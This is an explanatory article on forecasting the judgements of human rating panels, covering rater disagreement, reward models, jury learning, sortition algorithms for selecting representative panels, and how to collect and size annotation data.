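# Predicting the Judgements of Human Panels

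## What it means to predict a panel instead of a rater

Predicting the judgements of human panels is a branch of machine learning that forecasts how a specified group of people would decide a question they have not yet been asked. These people, called raters, label an item, compare two answers or judge a debate. A panel is a set of raters whose judgements are combined under a stated rule into one verdict. Developers want such forecasts because moderating comments or training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply. Most models trained on human judgements learn a single pooled answer, as if one average person had given every label. Panel methods instead predict each member's vote and combine the votes, or predict how the votes would split.

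The difference matters because raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how they split over length with an example from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each. A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a list of factors in 356 words, and the other leaves the choice to personal preference in 53. Raters disagreed, by more than a slight preference, about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, a similar collection, the figure was 24%.

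### Three prediction targets

Suppose 60% of a population prefers the short answer, A. A model could predict whether a particular rater would pick A. If that rater always likes brevity, a good rater model (a model of one identified person) should be nearly certain that they would, whatever everyone else thinks. A model could also predict the vote share, the fraction of a stated population that would pick A, which is 0.60 here. Or it could predict a panel's verdict, which depends on the vote share but also on how many people sit on the panel, who they are and how their votes combine. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), classifies methods similarly, by whether they predict a consensus label, individual raters, groups or the whole distribution of labels.

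The numbers come apart quickly. One rater drawn at random picks A with probability 0.60. Now draw five raters, let them vote independently, and take the majority. The chance that three particular raters pick A and the other two pick B is 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.03456. There are ten ways to choose which three, so a 3–2 vote for A has probability 0.346. The other outcomes work the same way:

| Votes for A | Ways it can happen | Probability | Verdict |
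|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.078 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 0.259 | A |
| 3 | 10 | 0.346 | A |
| 2 | 10 | 0.230 | B |
| 1 | 5 | 0.077 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | B |

The rows that end in A add up to 0.68. The sum rises to 0.75 for eleven raters and about 0.98 for 101, although the vote share is still 0.60. A model that outputs 0.60 therefore correctly predicts the population's vote share and the chance that a randomly picked member votes for A, but it underestimates the chance that an eleven-person panel chooses A.

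This calculation assumes that votes are independent, meaning that once the vote share is known, one rater's vote carries no information about the next rater's. Raters drawn at random who work alone come close to this. Raters recruited from one community, or confused by the same unclear instruction, do not. If all the members of a panel always vote alike, a panel of any size picks A with probability 0.60. The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, relies on the same assumption to show that majority votes become more reliable as more better-than-chance voters are added. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, note that the assumption often fails in practice. The figure of 0.68 also applies only before the panel's members are drawn. Once the five members are known, and three of them reliably prefer short answers, the panel will almost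 certainly pick A.

Real data show a similar gap between predicting one rater and predicting a panel. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, asked about 1,000 people what a good answer to a contested prompt should do and avoid, and used the resulting criteria to score new answers. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked three answers per prompt. The scores agreed with individual raters in a little over 60% of comparisons and with the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs. The two figures weight prompts differently, so averaging may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

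### What a majority label discards

Most training datasets don't record enough information to tell these targets apart. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the common practice of collecting several labels per item, reducing them to one "correct" label by majority vote or averaging, and training a model to reproduce that label. There are usually three to five labels per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023).

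If only the majority choice is kept, a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote enter training as the same label. That label doesn't record how close the vote was, who dissented, or whether the same people dissent repeatedly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of raters who split 60/40 between direct answers and answers with caveats. A model fitted to the pooled preference will favour directness and serve the 40% poorly. The split is easy to keep. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) records the fraction of votes for each answer and counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for A, one for B and one tie become 0.7 for A.

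Majority labels are also unstable on divisive items. A five-person panel from the 60/40 population returns B 32% of the time, so two such panels judging the same item reach opposite verdicts with probability 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or 43%. Davani and colleagues describe how, in hate-speech data, two posts containing the same phrase can go to different raters and get opposite labels. The model has to treat the contradiction as noise, even if every rater was consistent.

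*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) measured some of the damage on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts that three raters each marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters split on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the unanimous test posts and about 58% of the split ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since replacing one rater could have changed a 2–1 label. The classifier's misplaced confidence is harder to justify. On posts where the raters had divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.71.

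### Reward models and AI debate

Two methods of training AI systems directly use forecasts of human judgement, and in both, the choice of target affects what the system learns.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the usual stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly. This process relies on the assumption that combining raters' judgements recovers the true signal when they disagree.

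Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores r of two answers into a probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The meaning of that probability depends on the training labels. Training on every individual vote for items that split 60/40 gives a best-fitting score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which the formula converts back to 0.60. Training on the majority labels of five-person panels for the same items gives a gap of ln(0.683/0.317), about 0.77, which converts to 0.68. This second model predicts the majority verdict of a five-person panel, so anyone who reads its output as a vote share will think opinion is less divided than it is.

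Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on all the individual labels. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the first model gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.79, and the second gave 0.67. But both models did slightly worse than chance at detecting seriously divisive pairs. Part of the difficulty is that a gap of zero between two answers' scores could mean either that the population is evenly split or that it has no preference.

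In AI debate, an oversight method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a person who could not settle a hard question alone can do so after each side has attacked the other's case. Training the debaters requires a verdict on every practice debate, more than human judges can readily provide, so a developer may instead use a model that predicts what human judges would decide. A debater then gains from persuading more than a bare majority of a panel if the model predicts the vote share, but not if it predicts only the verdict.

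### Error and real disagreement

Whether a prediction should reflect a minority vote depends on why people cast it. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) trace variation in labels to ambiguous items, divergent interpretations and simple mistakes. A rater who skims a post and clicks the wrong button would correct the label on a second look, but two raters with different ideas of what counts as offensive will still disagree after reading carefully.

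The meaning of a majority vote depends on whether the question has one right answer. Resnick and colleagues contrast a tumour on a scan, which is either there or not, with a joke, which some people find funny and others don't. If 40% of radiologists misread a scan, independently of one another, the majority of a panel of 101 will be right about 98% of the time. If 40% of people dislike a joke, the majority of a panel of 101 will like it about 98% of the time, and the panel's verdict will leave out the people who don't. Content moderation can be treated either way. A platform may hold that its policy fixes one right answer for every post, or it may treat a post that 90% of raters call dehumanising as worse than one that 60% do.

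Raters make errors often enough that a split vote alone is weak evidence that their values differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Xu and Jurgens cite work on four language tasks in which raters were inconsistent about a quarter of the time. If all raters shared one view and each reported it wrongly one time in five, at random, their repeat answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a five-person panel would be unanimous on only about a third of items. A fairer test compares how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. The two rates are equal if random error of this kind is the only cause of split votes, whereas real disagreement makes people agree with each other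 less often than with themselves.

Other evidence suggests that much disagreement is real. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of divisive pairs by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In one example, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server is like, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the request. The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, so the percentage is a rough estimate.

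Muhumuza and colleagues could check this more directly because HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. If careless reading caused the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive", raters who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. In 58% of such pairs, more than half of the words that either rater highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters seem to have responded to the same content but set different thresholds for hate. But with only three raters per post, the researchers could not tell whether a given 2–1 split came from a misreading or from a different standard.

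DICES is a set of conversations with an AI chatbot that raters judged for safety. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings on each of 350 conversations. The majority rating differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe", and on only 4% was it the reverse. Random errors would be unlikely to favor one direction so strongly, so the raters and experts probably applied different standards.

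Some differences between raters come from their values rather than their standards of care or the wording of a task. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. When 15,000 people in five countries chose among chatbot answers that expressed different values, their preferences varied widely within every country. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), based on rankings by about 1,000 people, also acknowledges disagreements "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

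### Specifying the panel

If some disagreement is real, a verdict means little unless we know whose it is. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which two crowd raters agreed with each other and two expert raters did too. The experts and the crowd chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. These differences largely cancelled out when averaged over many items, and both groups ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Jha suggests, but did not test, that averaging would not protect a reward model in the same way, because it learns from the label on each item.

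*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) made panel composition an explicit input. The user specifies which people or groups hold seats, and in what proportion. In a sample output, the system predicts that 8 of 12 jurors would vote to call a comment toxic and, separately, that 85% of juries sampled to the same specification would reach that verdict.

A predicted panel is a forecast about particular people, and a real panel of those people can prove it wrong. A panel of language models instead pools the outputs of several AI judges. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports 94% agreement among four models on whether answers to legal questions were correct. This is useful evidence that the labels do not depend on the choice of model, but it does not show how any group of people would vote. AI judges may also agree more with one group of people than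 with another. All three that Jha tested matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts' majority, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

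## Choosing whose judgements the panel represents

Every dataset of human judgements already has a panel, even if nobody chose it. A model trained on majority labels learns to predict the majority view of the people who happened to do the labelling. Gordon and colleagues call these people the implicit jury, and they measured its makeup in a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They calculated each demographic group's share of the raters for every comment, averaged those shares over the dataset, and found that the implicit jury was 74% White.

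Datasets for training chatbots can be more lopsided. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with over 13,000 volunteer contributors, who were 89.1% male and had a median age of 26. Peking University built its PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset with 28 hired raters. Language models used in place of raters also match some groups better than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' labels with those of human raters. In three of its four datasets, the models' labels were closest to those of raters in the categories 30–50, female and Oceania, and furthest from those of raters in the categories 18–30, male and sub-Saharan Africa.

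Removing raters to clean the data also changes whose judgements the panel represents, even if there is good reason to remove them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

### Candidates for the seats

A cross-section of the general public is the natural choice for a system that everyone uses, since no group starts with an advantage. The drawback is that the judgements of small groups are often missing or outvoted. Suppose 5% of people recognise a coded insult because it is aimed at them. A random twelve-person panel will include none of them 54% of the time (0.95¹²), and when it does include any, they will usually be outnumbered.

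The users of a service have a different claim to be represented, because they live with the results and know the local norms. Gordon and colleagues imagine the owner of a news-sharing site who installs a standard toxicity classifier, finds that her members keep disagreeing with it, and builds a panel that resembles them instead. But a panel of current users leaves out people who have already left because of abuse, as well as outsiders whom the users attack.

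Seats could also go to the people a decision affects. Women and Black people are frequent targets of online harassment, so Gordon and colleagues suggest giving them a central place on a toxicity panel. They may notice harms that others miss. Deciding who counts as affected is difficult, though. Removing a post also affects its author, and a panel of only likely targets would not represent the author's interest in being heard.

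The case for using experts is strongest when a question has a right answer, as with a medical scan. On contested questions, experts may apply a different standard from everyone else, as they sometimes did in Jha's comparison with crowd raters. The public may still prefer experts. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 US Facebook users decisions about divisive posts, and randomly attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. On a legitimacy scale with a 20-point range, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, although the researchers had predicted that juries would score higher than experts. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it. The descriptions were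 brief, so the scores reflect people's ideas about experts and juries more than experience of either.

The last option is to change the panel with the item, as journals pick reviewers to suit each paper. Gordon and colleagues sketch a panel with six fixed seats and six that go to women if the post contains "#metoo" or to Black raters if it contains "#blm". This puts people with relevant experience on each panel without giving any group permanent control. But verdicts then depend partly on the rule that assigns these seats, which can be crude. In their sample code, a post with both tags gets women of any race in the six variable seats, because the program stops at the first match. Two equally insulting posts could also get opposite verdicts only because different people judged them.

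### Who is entitled to choose

Gordon and colleagues hold that the developer is responsible for choosing openly whose judgements the panel represents, preferably with the people the choice affects. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right panel depends on why the raters' judgements should count.

Designers may use raters to extend their own judgement to cases they don't have time for. In that case, they should pick raters who think as they do and can overrule them freely, and the panel doesn't need to be representative. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

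Raters may instead supply evidence, in which case they need relevant knowledge if the question is factual. When the question is about what a community thinks, they need to resemble that community or at least know its opinions well. Coyne adds that a wide range of raters can matter more than a proportional sample for judgements about harm, because outsiders often cannot anticipate how a decision will hurt someone.

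Finally, raters may have some authority to decide as a group, as a sort of "mini-legislature", though no single rater has it. Coyne thinks a group could acquire this authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Screening raters for agreement with the developer would destroy the independence that this authority depends on.

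Coyne places jury learning in this last category because it settles disputes by who the jurors are. The fit is awkward, since a developer can choose the jury's make-up and see the resulting verdicts before committing to it. The site owner in Gordon and colleagues' story tries out panels until the decisions "start making a lot more sense to her and her community members". She later invites other members to test panels and agree on one, but by then the raters are at least partly extending her own judgement.

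Calling such a panel democratic would also wrongly shift blame from the developer to the panel. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that experts or the public decided while it keeps most of the control. Gordon and colleagues see the same risk in their own system, and answer that whoever deploys a classifier remains accountable for its decisions. A developer who wants to claim more legitimacy for a panel has reason to set its composition before seeing any verdicts and to choose individual members at random.

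### Random selection with quotas

Organisers of citizens' assemblies have worked on this problem for decades. An assembly is a group of randomly selected people who discuss a public question and either advise on it or, less often, decide it. This random selection is called sortition. As *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains, a simple lottery over the whole population gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen, but can produce a panel that leaves out entire groups.

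Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts typical response rates at 2–5% and notes that the volunteers tend to include too many college graduates. Organisers therefore invite thousands of people at random, then draw the panel from those who volunteer, subject to quotas such as "between 19 and 21 women out of 40".

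Quotas make people's chances of selection unequal. Suppose 150 graduates and 50 non-graduates volunteer for 40 seats, and the quotas require 20 of each. A graduate's chance of selection is 20/150, or 13%, while a non-graduate's is 20/50, or 40%. If everyone had the same 20% chance, graduates would fill about 30 of the seats.

Quotas make some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection unavoidable, but older methods produced far more than the quotas required. Flanigan and colleagues examined LEGACY, an algorithm that a leading British organiser had used, on data from ten real assemblies. It filled seats one at a time and was designed only to avoid breaking a quota later. In nine of the ten assemblies, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, where 1,727 people competed for 110 seats, the average chance was 6.4% and the lowest was at most 0.03%. The volunteers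 with the lowest chances tended to have many characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool.

Their replacement, LEXIMIN, controls those chances directly. It builds a collection of panels that all meet the quotas, adding panels until no further one would help. It assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest chance of selection for any person is as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It then draws one panel at random according to those probabilities. In the same 1,727-person pool, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6%.

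LEXIMIN has a weakness that matters for anyone recruiting raters online. It pushes low chances up without limiting high ones, so a volunteer who falsely claims a scarce combination of characteristics can become certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose an alternative called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

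If the average chance is 10%, a lottery with chances from 2% to 30% scores 30/10 + 10/2 = 8. One with chances from 5% to 40% scores 40/10 + 10/5 = 6, which is better because raising the lowest chance improves the score more than raising the highest chance worsens it. On real assembly data, Goldilocks's lowest chances were close to LEXIMIN's, and its highest chances were near the smallest achievable.

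*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that a panel with the right numbers of women and of young people may still have the wrong number of young women. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, found that LEXIMIN makes this problem worse because it spreads its probability over only a few panels. Their algorithm, MAXENTROPY, instead gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels contained more distinct combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN's and, when the researchers hid one set of quotas, such as those for age, were more likely to satisfy them by chance. However, MAXENTROPY treated individuals less equally. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest individual chance of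 selection averaged 3.4%, against 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A slower version keeps LEXIMIN's selection chances and recovers nearly all the diversity.

Datasets of ratings are also pools of volunteers, so developers can apply the same methods to them. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used LEXIMIN on PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with ratings from 1,394 people. They drew a 145-member panel to match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one language model on only the panel's preferences and another on everyone's. An AI judge compared the two models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on, and the panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons.

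Demographic balance may not have caused the gain. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from the US part of the study. The team also trained a model on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of selection, and proved that this has the same objective as training on the average panel. That model won only 52.0% of the time. The models ranked the same after shorter training, but the team drew only one panel, so its result may have been due to luck.

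Weighting can still help when a pool is skewed in a known way. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated a population split equally between people quick to call a tweet offensive and people slow to do so. Their skewed pool had two slow raters for every quick one. Dividing each type's share of the population by its share of the pool gives weights of 0.5/0.67 = 0.75 for the slow raters and 0.5/0.33 = 1.5 for the quick ones. Each quick rater's label should therefore count twice as much as a slow rater's, and the method does this by copying the quick raters' labels.

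A model trained on the repaired data predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool, while a model trained on the unrepaired data did worse. The models predicted a simple yes or no about equally well, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the skew. The repair gave no clear benefit for hate speech, a much rarer label, except on ambiguous tweets. Because the repair copies existing labels, it also cannot add an opinion that nobody in the pool holds.

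### What moderators chose

Organisers of assemblies usually aim to match the population, but moderators of online communities did not when given a free choice. Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators, nearly all of whom worked on the chat platform Discord, and asked them to design a twelve-seat panel for an imaginary social network. Each moderator saw one of five sets of sample comments, then specified the race, gender and political affiliation of the panel's members. The researchers analysed 16 of the panels, excluding two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone", when in the system it meant people who had described themselves as "Other".

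The moderators' panels had 2.9 times the implicit panel's share of non-White members. The implicit panel was 26% non-White, so the moderators gave non-White raters about nine of the twelve seats. The share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high, partly because the dataset had very few non-binary raters.

These panels were diverse but not representative. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and the average panel included between five and six of the seven available racial categories. Ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. One gave fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. Moderators might have chosen differently if they had seen other sample comments, and they had only three characteristics to choose from.

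The researchers then predicted each panel's ratings of a set of test comments and compared them with the output of a standard classifier trained on pooled labels. On average, 13.6% of decisions switched between toxic and non-toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across moderators. Decisions switched more often on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict switched, and 37.2% of the time about the others. This is to be expected, because changing the panel doesn't change the verdict on a comment that everyone rates the same way.

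The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of composition, though. The standard classifier had a different panel, but it was also a different kind of model, and it predicted even the average rating of the dataset's own raters less accurately than jury learning did. Some decisions would therefore probably have changed even if the moderators had reproduced the implicit panel. Running jury learning with the implicit panel's composition and then with each moderator's would separate the effect of composition from the effect of the model.

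### Reversing a verdict by moving seats

A developer can test how much a single verdict depends on the panel's composition. Gordon and colleagues' system searches for the smallest change of seats that would reverse the decision, and they call the resulting panel a counterfactual jury.

Raters in their dataset scored comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the search treats a comment as toxic if the panel's average exceeds 1. Suppose the model predicts an average score of 0.8 from group A and 1.3 from group B. A twelve-seat panel with eight members from A and four from B gives

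(8 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.3) / 12 = 11.6 / 12 = 0.97

so the comment stays up. Moving one seat from A to B gives

(7 × 0.8 + 5 × 1.3) / 12 = 12.1 / 12 = 1.01

and the comment is toxic. Each seat that moves raises the average by (1.3 − 0.8)/12, or about 0.04, so a single seat can decide any comment that falls within that distance of the threshold. If the groups' scores were 0.8 and 0.9, no division of the seats would reverse the verdict.

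With more than two groups, there may be many ways to cross the line. The search squares the change in each group's number of seats, adds up the squares and picks the composition with the smallest total. Moving two seats from A to B gives a total of 2² + 2² = 8, while moving one seat from A to B and another from C to D gives only 4. Several small adjustments can therefore have a smaller total than one large one, so the "smallest change" does not always move the fewest seats.

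A one-seat reversal is a useful sign that a verdict is fragile, but the predictions themselves may also be wrong. The system's predictions of ten-person averages were off by 0.27 on average, several times the effect of moving a seat in this example, so a real panel with the original eight and four seats might well have called the comment toxic.

### Demographic seats and attitudes

Allocating seats by race or gender controls verdicts only as far as race and gender predict votes. A study of mock jurors suggests that attitudes can predict votes better. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) recruited 410 people online to judge a case in which a worker claimed to have been wrongfully dismissed. Participants answered questions about their background, experience and beliefs, then read a summary of the case and were asked to side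 with the worker or the employer. The researchers excluded anyone who chose neither.

Three professional jury consultants, whom lawyers hire to advise on jury selection, read the questionnaires and predicted which way each person leaned. The researchers trained two simple models on 273 of the jurors and tested them against the consultants on the other 137:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
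| Majority vote of three consultants | 69.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, which copies the verdicts of the most similar jurors | 79.6% |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 81.8% |

The published error rates imply that 78 of the 137 jurors took the same side, so always guessing that side would have been right 57% of the time. The consultants were more accurate than that, and the models were more accurate than the consultants. The random forest was right about 12 percentage points more often than the consultants (95% confidence interval 6 to 20).

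Adding race and gender to the models did not change their accuracy. The strongest predictor was whether jurors thought diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups. But some questions came very close to asking for the verdict. For example, jurors had to say which side would have a harder time convincing them in an employment discrimination case. Attitudes would probably predict less well if the questionnaire had covered unrelated matters, or if the same answers had to predict judgements on thousands of different items. The study also covered only one case, and the jurors never deliberated.

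A toxicity panel with equal numbers of men and women could lean heavily one way if all its members shared a view about free speech. Organisers could also set quotas for attitudes if they had asked raters about them, but the answers would also help anyone who wanted to choose a panel that would reach a particular verdict. In US courts, the 1986 ruling in *Batson v. Kentucky* bars lawyers from striking jurors because of their race, but Murthy and colleagues warn that a model can learn proxies for race even without data on race.

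### Stacking, uniform groups and privacy

A developer with a predicted panel can try one composition after another and see the verdicts, whereas someone who stacks a real jury has to guess how its members will vote. The search for a counterfactual jury will also find the smallest change that produces the desired answer. Gordon and colleagues accept that their system does nothing to prevent this, and that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They reply that every classifier reflects somebody's views, and that an open choice is often better than an accidental one. They want organisations to publish their panels' compositions and let outsiders try other panels on a public version of the tool. People with a stake in the outcome could then object to a composition, as lawyers can object under *Batson* when the other side removes jurors.

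Publication would expose a blatantly stacked panel, but not how many other panels the developer had tried and rejected. Assemblies have a stronger safeguard against interference with the draw. For one in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers turn LEXIMIN's output into a numbered list of 1,000 panels and choose among them with lottery machines during a live event. Volunteers could check their own chances by counting how many of the panels included them. However, organisers still set the quotas, and a lottery cannot correct bias in them.

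Labelling a seat "Black woman" also encourages people to treat whoever fills it as speaking for all Black women. To counter this, Gordon and colleagues predict individuals' votes instead of a group's. Their system fills each panel 100 times with different people who fit the description, reports how often the verdict changes, and shows where each juror falls within their own group. It also rejects a composition if the dataset has too few matching raters. Judgements vary widely within groups. A version of the model given raters' groups but not their identities achieved less than a third of the full model's improvement over a standard classifier. Gordon and colleagues concede that the system must still return a single verdict, which can hide this variation from anyone who reads only the verdict.

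Filling seats by identity requires personal information about raters, which may include sensitive facts such as their sexual orientation. Even if names are removed, attackers could identify people by linking this information to other data. Gordon and colleagues propose warning raters about this risk before they start. They also suggest that future work draw on differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much a system's output can reveal about any one person. But they want their tool open to the public so that anyone can examine a panel, and the tool displays each juror's background and every label that person gave. Neither safeguard would fully resolve this conflict between openness and privacy. Their test data included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, and a few more details, such as age and education, could single one of them out.

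## Collecting the judgements a panel model learns from

A developer can include people in a panel model only if their judgements were recorded separately, and few datasets of chatbot preferences record them that way. Jha needed two groups of raters for the same items but could not use HelpSteer2, because its public files contain combined scores for each answer and do not identify the raters.

### What to record

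The basic record is one row per vote, with the item, the choice and an identifier for the rater. The identifier can be a random code, as long as it stays the same across items. Without it, a developer can see that two of five people dissented on each of twenty comments, but not whether they were the same two. A lasting code also lets researchers return to the same people. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier and linked their new judgements to the old ones. When these participants saw the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed it still reflected their preferences.

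The toxicity data used for jury learning came without rater identifiers, according to Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in *When the Majority is Wrong*. They therefore treated each distinct set of background and survey answers as one person. This mostly worked, because fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater.

Filling seats by group requires background information about raters, but not all of it has to be demographic. Fleisig and colleagues predicted individual ratings of comments on a scale from 0 to 4. A model given only the comment was off by 0.88 on average. Adding either the raters' demographics or their answers about online experiences and opinions, such as whether they had ever been a target of toxic content, cut the error to 0.79. Adding both cut it to 0.69. A developer who only wants accurate predictions could therefore start with the questions about experiences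 and opinions, which are less intrusive.

The exact instructions define what people are voting on. Before collecting the toxicity data, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 300 people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". About a tenth of those asked about "toxic" mentioned comments that were off-topic or not constructive, but none of those asked about "hateful" did. The share of people who call a comment "toxic" therefore doesn't measure the share who would call it "hateful".

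Developers should also keep every answer that a rater could have chosen, since raters cannot show a preference for an answer they were not offered. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models and found that only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

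### How many raters per item

Suppose a fraction p of a population would vote for answer A, and m people drawn at random vote independently. Score each vote 1 for A and 0 for B. The average score is p, and the variance of a single vote is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent votes add up, so the total of m votes has variance m·p(1 − p). Dividing the total by m to get a share divides the variance by m², which leaves

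variance of the estimated share = p(1 − p)/m

The standard error, or how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is the square root of this. At p = 0.6 it is 0.22 for five raters, 0.15 for ten and 0.07 for fifty. With five raters, a 60% item can easily come out at 40% or 80%. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

A fixed number of judgements also has to cover enough items, which limits the size of each panel. Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 judgements, and vote shares average 0.5 across items with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer estimates the average share over all items, the variance of the estimate is 0.04/N from the choice of N items plus 0.21/1,000 from the votes, provided all the votes are independent. The standard error is 0.020 with 200 items and five raters each, and 0.047 with 20 items and fifty raters each. The first design therefore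 estimates the average more than twice as accurately, although the second estimates the share for any particular item about three times as accurately.

Kumar and colleagues settled on five raters after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. After five ratings, 78% of comments had come within 10% of their final average, and further raters added little. This comparison overstates the accuracy of five ratings, because the final average includes those same five. By the formula above, the average of the first five votes on a 60% item typically differs from the average of all ten by 0.15, but from the population's share by 0.22.

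More recent studies suggest that the best split depends on what the data are for. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated two AI models, one that answered just like the human population and one with some random answers mixed in. They counted how many human judgements it took to tell reliably which was better. For each of five datasets, 1,000 or fewer judgements were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

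That simulation treated every vote as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. On the DICES safety data, comparing whole distributions of ratings required 1,000 judgements, best split into ten conversations with 100 raters each. Comparing only majority verdicts required 5,000, with 40 raters per conversation. On the toxicity data, one rater per comment was best for majority verdicts. However, each comment had only five real raters, so the larger simulated panels reused the same people.

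The toxicity data also show why a dataset should record which raters rated which batch of items. The same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, so if they happened to be strict, all 20 look more toxic. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 judgements seemed enough to compare majority verdicts, but the figure rose to 2,500 when it kept each batch together. None of the datasets that *Who and What?* (2026) assessed included batch identifiers.

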